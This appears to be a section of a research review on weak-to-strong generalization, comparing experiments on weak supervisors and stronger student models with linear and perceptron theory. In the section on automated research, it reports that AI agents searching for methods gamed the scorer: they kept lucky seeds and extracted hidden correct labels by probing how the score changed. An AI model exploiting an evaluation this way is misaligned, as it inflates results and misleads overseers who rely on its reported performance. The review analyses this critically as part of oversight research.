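In 2024, the research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5-0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The gap between these models was much smaller than the largest in the original study. The student outperformed its supervisor on 21 of 25 datasets, and all models were nearly perfect on the other four. EleutherAI measured performance by ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A PGR based on this measure is not on the same scale as one based on accuracy.

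The confidence loss did better than the plain loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is compatible with the original results, in which the confidence loss mattered mainly for larger gaps between supervisor and student.

EleutherAI also used the trained student to relabel its training set, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. In the replica calculations for noisy data, a round of relabelling reduces random errors, but two rounds gave no consistent improvement in EleutherAI's experiments. The remaining errors may have been systematic, or the first round of training may already have elicited nearly all of the student's knowledge about the tasks. EleutherAI favours the second explanation.

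Jeon and colleagues tested newer models and made labelling harder by giving the supervisor unfamiliar data. The table shows accuracy with plain fine-tuning. The review task was to judge the sentiment of Amazon reviews by unfamiliar reviewers. In the medical task, the supervisor was trained on Indian exam questions and labelled American ones.

| Task | Supervisor | Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
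| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 68.6% | 72.2% | 0.11 |
| Reviews | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 0.30 |
| Reviews | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-14B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 75.7% | 0.50 |
| Medical exams | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Meditron-7B | 25.7% | 26.0% | 27.6% | 0.18 |
| Medical exams | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Meditron-70B | 25.7% | 27.6% | 36.4% | 0.18 |

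The two Meditron students have the same PGR, but the larger one gained about six times as many percentage points. The gap between its weak supervisor and its ceiling was larger by a similar factor, so PGR does not reflect the difference in gains.

On images, the student could end up worse than its supervisor when the data were unfamiliar. This happened for 11 of 19 kinds of distortion when a supervisor trained on ordinary photographs labelled distorted ones. On photographs from new camera sites, hospitals and time periods, plain fine-tuning had an average PGR of 0.02. The gap between supervisor and ceiling averaged about 36 points on these photographs, so a small denominator cannot explain the low value. Using three supervisors with learned weights raised the average PGR to 0.16.

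Elsewhere, the gap between supervisor and ceiling was so small that PGR was almost meaningless. On reviews by familiar reviewers, one method for combining supervisors produced a student 3.5 points less accurate than its supervisor. The ceiling was only 1.6 points above the supervisor, so PGR was −2.18.

Jeon and colleagues also tested text generation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a smaller model's judgements of which replies were more harmless, and GPT-4o judged the trained model's replies. Plain training gave a PGR of 0.22 to 0.23, and using three supervisors with learned weights raised it to 0.53 to 0.59. The result for plain training is closer to OpenAI's results on reward modelling than to its results on the language benchmarks. Large models may have less knowledge for weak labels to bring out when the task is judging which of two replies people prefer.

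*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that weak models can also help during pretraining. Its main experiments used the Llama 3 architecture and 50 billion tokens of text, and the benefit persisted in a run with 300 billion tokens. In a test with the Qwen3 architecture, the student had 0.5 billion parameters and the only weaker supervisor had 0.4 billion, a far smaller gap than in most fine-tuning experiments. In pretraining distillation, the student also usually learns from the original text, which gives it information independent of the supervisor.

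### Filtering out unreliable labels

The best recent results come from methods that supplement the weak labels with other information. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether each weak label is correct, and keeps only the labels with the highest scores. The network takes the supervisor's internal activations as input, because they can contain signs of an error that are not visible in the answer. It learns from correct labels on a related benchmark, so it needs no correct labels for the target task. For chess, the correct labels came from other puzzles of the same kind.

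The table compares students trained on equal numbers of examples. The question-answering accuracies are averages over five multiple-choice benchmarks, and the maths problems come from AIME, an American competition.

| Task, supervisor and student | Supervisor | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
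| Questions, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Maths, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The first row shows how misleading PGR can be when the student is already good. With random weak labels, OLMo2-13B has a PGR of 0.83. But without any training its PGR would be 0.81, so the labels contributed almost nothing. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a different measure, called recovery, which starts from the untrained student's performance:

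recovery = (student − untrained student) / (student with correct labels − untrained student).

By this measure, random weak labels achieve 12% and filtered ones 96%. A report that gives only PGR or only recovery is incomplete, because PGR shows whether the student is better than its supervisor, while recovery shows how much of the benefit of correct labels the weak ones provide.

In chess, part of the recovery may come from learning the answer format. Every model in this setup scored 0% before fine-tuning, although the pretrained models of Burns and colleagues could solve many puzzles without it. The models here may have failed to give moves in the expected form, which wrong labels can teach as well as right ones. That would help explain how a student trained on labels from a supervisor with 6.9% accuracy reached 38.1%.

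Filtering mostly avoids systematic errors rather than solving them. About 98% of the selected labels were correct in question answering and 95% in chess, so these students trained on few of their supervisors' mistakes. In the maths experiments with Qwen3, training on a selection with 69% correct labels still gave about 90% of the benefit of training on correct ones. The filter worked less well when the researchers moved it to a task with a different answer format, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

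In the last row, filtered weak labels beat correct ones, which gives a PGR of 1.13. The two students trained on different puzzles, because the correctly labelled ones were chosen at random. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues put correct labels on the puzzles that the filter had chosen, accuracy was 43.6%, close to the 44.1% with weak labels, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The filter favoured easy puzzles, but random puzzles with the same mix of difficulties gave only 35.9%, so difficulty alone does not explain the advantage. A PGR above 1 here means that the strong ceiling was below what the model could reach with correct labels.

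Passing filtered labels up through the intermediate Qwen3 models raised the largest student's accuracy to 48.2%, compared with 39.1% for bootstrapping without a filter. However, each filter also uses information from correct labels.

### AI agents that searched for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for new methods in parallel. The agents could propose ideas, train models and share their findings. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

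Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time at a cost of about $18,000. They did better when each began with a different research direction. Otherwise, they soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as self-training.

One of their methods reached a PGR of 0.93. It resembles the solvable model by Yao and colleagues, in which unlabelled data determine a direction and weak labels determine only its sign. The method relies on a consistency rule that the better of two replies should remain the better one when they swap places. It fits a probe, without using any labels, to find a direction in the student's activations that satisfies this rule. The rule doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the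 weak labels. The student then trains mainly on examples where the probe and supervisor agree, and a random search adjusts its weights to make its answers more confident and consistent. The final prediction combines 16 such students.

The agents' score of 0.97 probably overestimates performance on new data. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set in effect became part of the search. Some tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Others extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether PGR went up or down. Agents also found methods that need no supervisor. In the maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, and in the coding task they ran the programs to see which worked. Wen and colleagues had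 chosen the chat task for the search because it was harder to exploit.

Tests on other tasks better show how general the methods are. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, while most hand-tuned baselines were around 0.2. Wen and colleagues allowed new settings for these tasks but no changes to the method. A second method worked on maths but failed on coding. It relied on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code.

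Wen and colleagues tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the untrained student's own preferences, and it had a PGR of 0.78 in the original search. On a set of helpfulness comparisons, it improved Sonnet 4's performance by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they only asked it to choose between "A" and "B" without reasoning first. It is still unclear whether methods found on a student with 4 billion parameters work on much larger models.

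### Comparing PGR with the solvable models

Most of these experiments count wrong answers, while most of the linear and random-feature models measure squared error. As in the random-feature example, the same student can have different PGRs by the two measures. Take a perceptron supervisor at 54° from the truth and a student at 27°. Their error rates are 30% and 15%, so with a perfect ceiling PGR is 0.5. If all weight vectors have length 1, their squared distances from the truth are 0.82 and 0.22, which gives a PGR of 0.74. For small angles, the relation is

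PGR in squared distance = 1 − (1 − PGR in error rate)².

A PGR of 0.97 in accuracy therefore neither confirms nor violates the quadratic limit on a student's squared error. The ceiling in the random-feature theory also has no error, while the ceiling in the experiments is a model trained on a limited number of correct labels, and a model trained on better-chosen examples can outperform it.

Whether the student beats its supervisor is a fairer comparison, but only if the theory and the experiments measure improvement the same way. In the ridge example, the student reduced its squared error by shrinking its weights, but its yes/no answers became no more accurate. For perceptrons on symmetric inputs, accuracy rises with overlap, so predictions about overlap carry over to accuracy. No student in the symmetric perceptron can improve on a frozen supervisor, so the gains in language models are enough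 to reject it as a description of them.

Trends in the student's accuracy are also comparable. A trend in PGR, however, can come from the ceiling, which changes with the student. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and every student reaches 65%, PGR falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as the ceiling rises from 70% to 80%, although no student has become worse. This may partly explain the falling PGR in chess, where accuracy levelled off as students grew.

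The effect of training time is perhaps the most useful comparison, because it needs only one student and the ceiling stays fixed. If a student's overlap with the truth rises and then falls, its accuracy should do the same. The reward-modelling students with much weaker supervisors followed this pattern, as the theory of early stopping in random-feature networks would predict. But a pretrained student that drifts towards its supervisor can produce the same curve. Measuring the student's accuracy before it trains on the weak labels helps to distinguish these cases. If it starts out more accurate than its supervisor and ends up level with it, training on those labels has removed knowledge it already had.

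## Experiments that vary one factor from the theory

Most of the experiments so far changed several things at once, such as the student's size and the difficulty of its task. Others varied one quantity that matters in the solvable models and held nearly everything else fixed. The cleanest ones compared random errors with systematic errors.

### Random and systematic errors at equal accuracy

The equilibrium calculations predict that random errors average out, while a student that can represent its supervisor's systematic errors learns them. Burns and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on a language model's internal activations for a set of science questions. The supervisors used only some of the activations available to the student, so the student could in principle copy the supervisors exactly. The supervisors learned from 10,000 correct labels and then labelled about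 13,000 other questions.

Students barely improved on these supervisors, and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. The researchers then randomly flipped some correct labels until the label set was only as accurate as the supervisors. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third test, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 activations. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, as the perceptron calculation for mixed errors predicts.

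Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned whole language models on artificial labels that were as accurate as a real weak supervisor's. Depending on the label set, they flipped the labels of random questions, the longest or shortest questions, or the questions on which the strong ceiling was least confident or most confidently right. PGR varied widely between these sets. Students very quickly learned errors that depended on length, but they often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random.

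A Hebbian perceptron can learn either the true rule or its reverse, depending on which labels are wrong. Suppose it has unlimited labels, 30% of them wrong. If the wrong labels are random, or belong to the inputs closest to the true boundary, it learns the true rule. If they belong to the 30% of inputs farthest from the boundary, it learns the reverse, because those inputs contribute most to its weights. In a language model, the closest counterparts to these inputs are probably the questions that the ceiling model answers correctly with the most confidence.

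In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into each question as somebody's opinion, making it trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. This fits the two-feature model of a pretrained student, because the added opinion makes the supervisor's answer easier to learn than the truth.

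Two results look like exceptions. *Strength from Weakness* (2020) trained image classifiers on correct labels and many more weak labels that were about 90% accurate. The error fell as a power of the number of correct labels, with an exponent of about 0.45 without weak labels, 0.81 with weak labels that had random errors, and 0.97 with weak labels from a trained network. The network's systematic errors thus did no more harm than random ones, probably because the correct labels helped the classifier correct them, which a student with only weak labels cannot do.

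*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences. A systematic shift in the grades barely affected performance on clean data, while random errors reduced it steadily. But a shift can leave the order of the answers largely intact, and then it has little effect on what a reward model learns. The experiment also didn't hold label accuracy equal across the two kinds of noise, so it doesn't contradict the results of Burns and colleagues.

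### More labels from the same supervisor

In some of the linear models, a student outperforms its supervisor only within a limited range of label counts. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) shows in an appendix that too many pseudo-labels also remove the advantage in language models, as Zeinalpour and Najafi note when citing it.

Busbridge and colleagues trained language models to match other models' next-token probabilities, without using the true next token as a target. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and the training text ranged from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. In some pairs, the student was larger than its supervisor. With limited training text, the student could reach a lower loss on real text than its supervisor. With more training text, the student's loss rose again and eventually matched the supervisor's.

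The students that outperformed their supervisors probably had losses lower by only about 1% or less. The formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results adds a positive term to the supervisor's loss to get the student's loss, so it always predicts that the student does worse. It still matches the measurements to within about 1%.

The experiment confirms the shape of the curve but not its cause. Busbridge and colleagues explain only why the student eventually matches its supervisor, which is that a larger student can represent the supervisor's function and, with enough examples, learns it everywhere. They say this does not explain why the student outperforms its supervisor before then. Most runs also used new text throughout, so students with more labels trained for longer. Early stopping in a random-feature network would produce the same rise and fall. Varying the number of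 labels at a fixed number of training steps would help separate the effect of more labels from that of longer training.

The linear theory also predicts that some students of limited width gain a second time when labels become very plentiful. This experiment could not test that prediction because the students that outperformed their supervisors were larger than those supervisors and could copy them.

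### How alike the two models' mistakes are

The mixing example for pretrained students assumed that the two models' errors were independent. If the cosine between their error directions is 0.3, a student that starts at an overlap of 0.7 with the truth can reach at most 0.72 under a supervisor whose overlap is 0.5, compared with 0.75 when the errors are independent. If the cosine is 0.59 or above, moving towards the supervisor does not help.

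Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this effect in language models. Their measure of similarity corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For instance, two models that are each 90% accurate on yes/no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer.

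The researchers paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used. They measured similarity before training the student, and defined gain as the student's improvement over its starting accuracy. Across the 180 runs, the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85.

Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, because a student that starts far behind its supervisor has more to gain, whatever mistakes it makes. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, still statistically significant. Similarity alone explains about 72% of the variance in gains, but only about 12% of the variance that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained. The correlation's direction agrees with the theory, but the researchers did not change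 similarity directly. They note that showing causation would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

On average, the student was 75.1% accurate before training and 82.5% after it. The supervisor was 79.2% accurate, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 86.3%. Goel and colleagues then looked at the questions that only one of these last two models answered correctly:

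| Who answers correctly | Approximate share of questions | Accuracy of the student trained on weak labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the model trained on correct labels | 10% | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor | 3% | 42.2% |

They attribute the first row to knowledge the student already had and the second to knowledge it gained from the supervisor. The second interpretation is less certain, because two training runs of the same model also differ on some questions by chance. If the student did gain knowledge from its supervisor, the strong ceiling is not a true upper limit. A student that combined everything the two models knew would be 89.2% accurate.

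Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two benchmarks and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, adding supervisors will help less, because averaging can't remove the errors they share.

### Mistakes on a minority group

Systematic errors often concentrate in unusual cases. A classifier trained on photographs of cows in pastures and camels in deserts may fail on a cow in a desert. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, solved a linear model of this situation. The supervisor's features mix the object with its background, while the student's features partly separate them. Both models can represent the true function, so their errors come from the limited number of correct labels the supervisor had.

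The supervisor's rule is most reliable for the mixture of groups it was trained on, much as a fitted line is most reliable near the middle of its data. A student that ignores the background learns the supervisor's average behaviour over the student's training inputs. The student therefore does best when those inputs contain about the same share of the minority group as the supervisor's training data, even if the test data are balanced.

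Suppose the supervisor has seen only the majority group and the student has plenty of pseudo-labels. In suitable units, the student's error is

1 + η²D,

where η is the minority's share of the student's data, and D is the squared distance between the groups relative to the variance within them. With D = 10, the error is 1 if the student also sees only the majority, and 3.5 if its data are balanced. On majority inputs, a supervisor with a single background feature has an error of 2, so the student with balanced data is worse than its supervisor there.

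Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets in which the minority made up at most 5% of the original training data. They used five pretrained image models as supervisors and students, and trained only the final classification layer. When the supervisor was trained on the original data, students gained on all four datasets if their own data had the same imbalance. The gain shrank as the student's data became more balanced. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, making the student's data more balanced helped. The same pattern held for accuracy on the worst-performing group in the three datasets that have a clearly defined one.

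The prediction passed this test, although it runs against the common practice of balancing the data to remedy this kind of bias. The supervisor stayed the same within each comparison, so changes in the gain reflect changes in the student. But the theory covers only mistakes that would disappear if the supervisor had more correct labels. More correct labels would not remove a shortcut that fits all of them, and the experiments do not separate the two kinds of mistake.

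Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which inputs belong to the minority. After the usual training, the student trains again on the inputs it is most confident about, with a loss that puts less weight on labels it strongly disagrees with. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons, by a relative 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. When the supervisor was biased and the student's data were balanced, the confident subset tended to contain fewer minority inputs. This brought the student's data closer to the supervisor's mixture, which should help according to the theory.

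### Better and worse supervisors

In most of the solvable models, a more accurate supervisor produces a more accurate student. Busbridge and colleagues tested this by holding the student fixed and varying the supervisor's size and training data. The student's final loss depended on the supervisor only through the supervisor's own loss. Improving the supervisor helped the student up to a point, then made it worse. This effect, called the capacity gap, arises when the supervisor is much stronger than the student.

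The supervisors that Busbridge and colleagues tested had similar architectures and learned from the same kind of text, so those with equal losses probably made similar errors. This may explain why only the supervisor's loss mattered in their experiments, even though in Li and Cai's theory two equally accurate supervisors can help a student by very different amounts. Burns and colleagues used artificial labels whose errors varied much more, and found that equally accurate labels produced very different students. No study has yet compared real supervisors with equal accuracy but deliberately different errors.

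*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* paired 24 supervisors with one student, which had 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens of training text. The student learned from both the real text and the supervisor's predictions. The table shows the student's relative improvement over ordinary pretraining for some of the supervisors. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The student's perplexity after ordinary pretraining was 12.2.

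| Supervisor's parameters and training tokens | Supervisor's perplexity | Gain on similar text | Gain on other kinds of text | Gain on benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 billion, 10 billion | 21.2 | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 0.7 billion, 30 billion | 16.3 | −1.2% | −0.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.7 billion, 100 billion | 13.7 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion, 50 billion | 12.1 | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
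| 1.7 billion, 300 billion | 10.2 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion, 300 billion | 8.3 | 4.3% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| 8.0 billion, 300 billion | 6.8 | 4.0% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

Gains mostly rose with the supervisor's quality, then leveled off or fell. For each kind of evaluation, the researchers reported the best of six weightings of the supervisor against the real text, so gains of around 1% may be partly luck. The weakest supervisors worked best at the lowest weight tested, and training on a supervisor's predictions alone was generally worse than mixing them with real text.

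*Ambient LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, using a supervisor's blurred predictions only to keep the student from overfitting. For both students, the larger supervisor led to an equal or lower loss than the smaller one in all five subject areas. The larger student's loss on news was 1.68 with the larger supervisor and 1.96 with the smaller one. But the larger supervisor was also a copy of the model that student started from, so the comparison changes the supervisor's similarity to the student as well as its quality. In ordinary distillation, *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compared three supervisors on the same prompts, and the strongest one produced the best student.

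### Gaussian inputs, linear students and infinite size

The experiments give some indication of which differences between the theory and real training matter. The assumption of Gaussian inputs seems the least important, since the linear classifiers of Burns and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues used real activations and image features, and their results still went in the predicted direction. The assumption that inputs have no preferred direction matters much more, because it rules out any gain from a frozen perceptron supervisor.

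The effect of linearity is less clear. Burns and colleagues repeated their main experiment with linear classifiers on frozen models and found the same trends as with full fine-tuning, although fine-tuning gave better results. Moniri and Hassani cite a 2024 experiment in which updating the student's features gave a much larger gain than training only a linear layer. A linear theory may therefore predict the direction of an effect but underestimate its size. Busbridge and colleagues reproduced the capacity gap in kernel regression, which is linear in its trained weights, so the gap doesn't require a nonlinear student.

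Experiments also differ from the theory in their loss function. Some general theorems on the student's gain assume that an average of two possible students is also a possible student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* notes that classifiers usually violate this assumption, because they convert their scores into probabilities with a nonlinear function. The paper proves a version without the assumption, in which the student's expected error is at most the supervisor's, minus the average disagreement between them, plus a remainder. The remainder vanishes if the student matches the average of all the supervisors that could have led to it. Language-model experiments normally have only one supervisor, so researchers cannot easily check how close a student is to that average.

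The theory's assumption of infinite size is unlikely to explain most mismatches with experiments. Simulations with a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions already follow many of the formulas closely, although sharp thresholds become gradual in small systems. The harder problem is counting dimensions. The formulas depend on the number of labels per dimension, and nobody knows how to count the effective dimensions of a language model during fine-tuning. The number of weights is a poor substitute, because fine-tuning may change the model's behaviour in far fewer independent ways. Experiments can therefore test whether a student's advantage rises and then falls as the number of labels increases, but not whether it disappears at the number the theory predicts.
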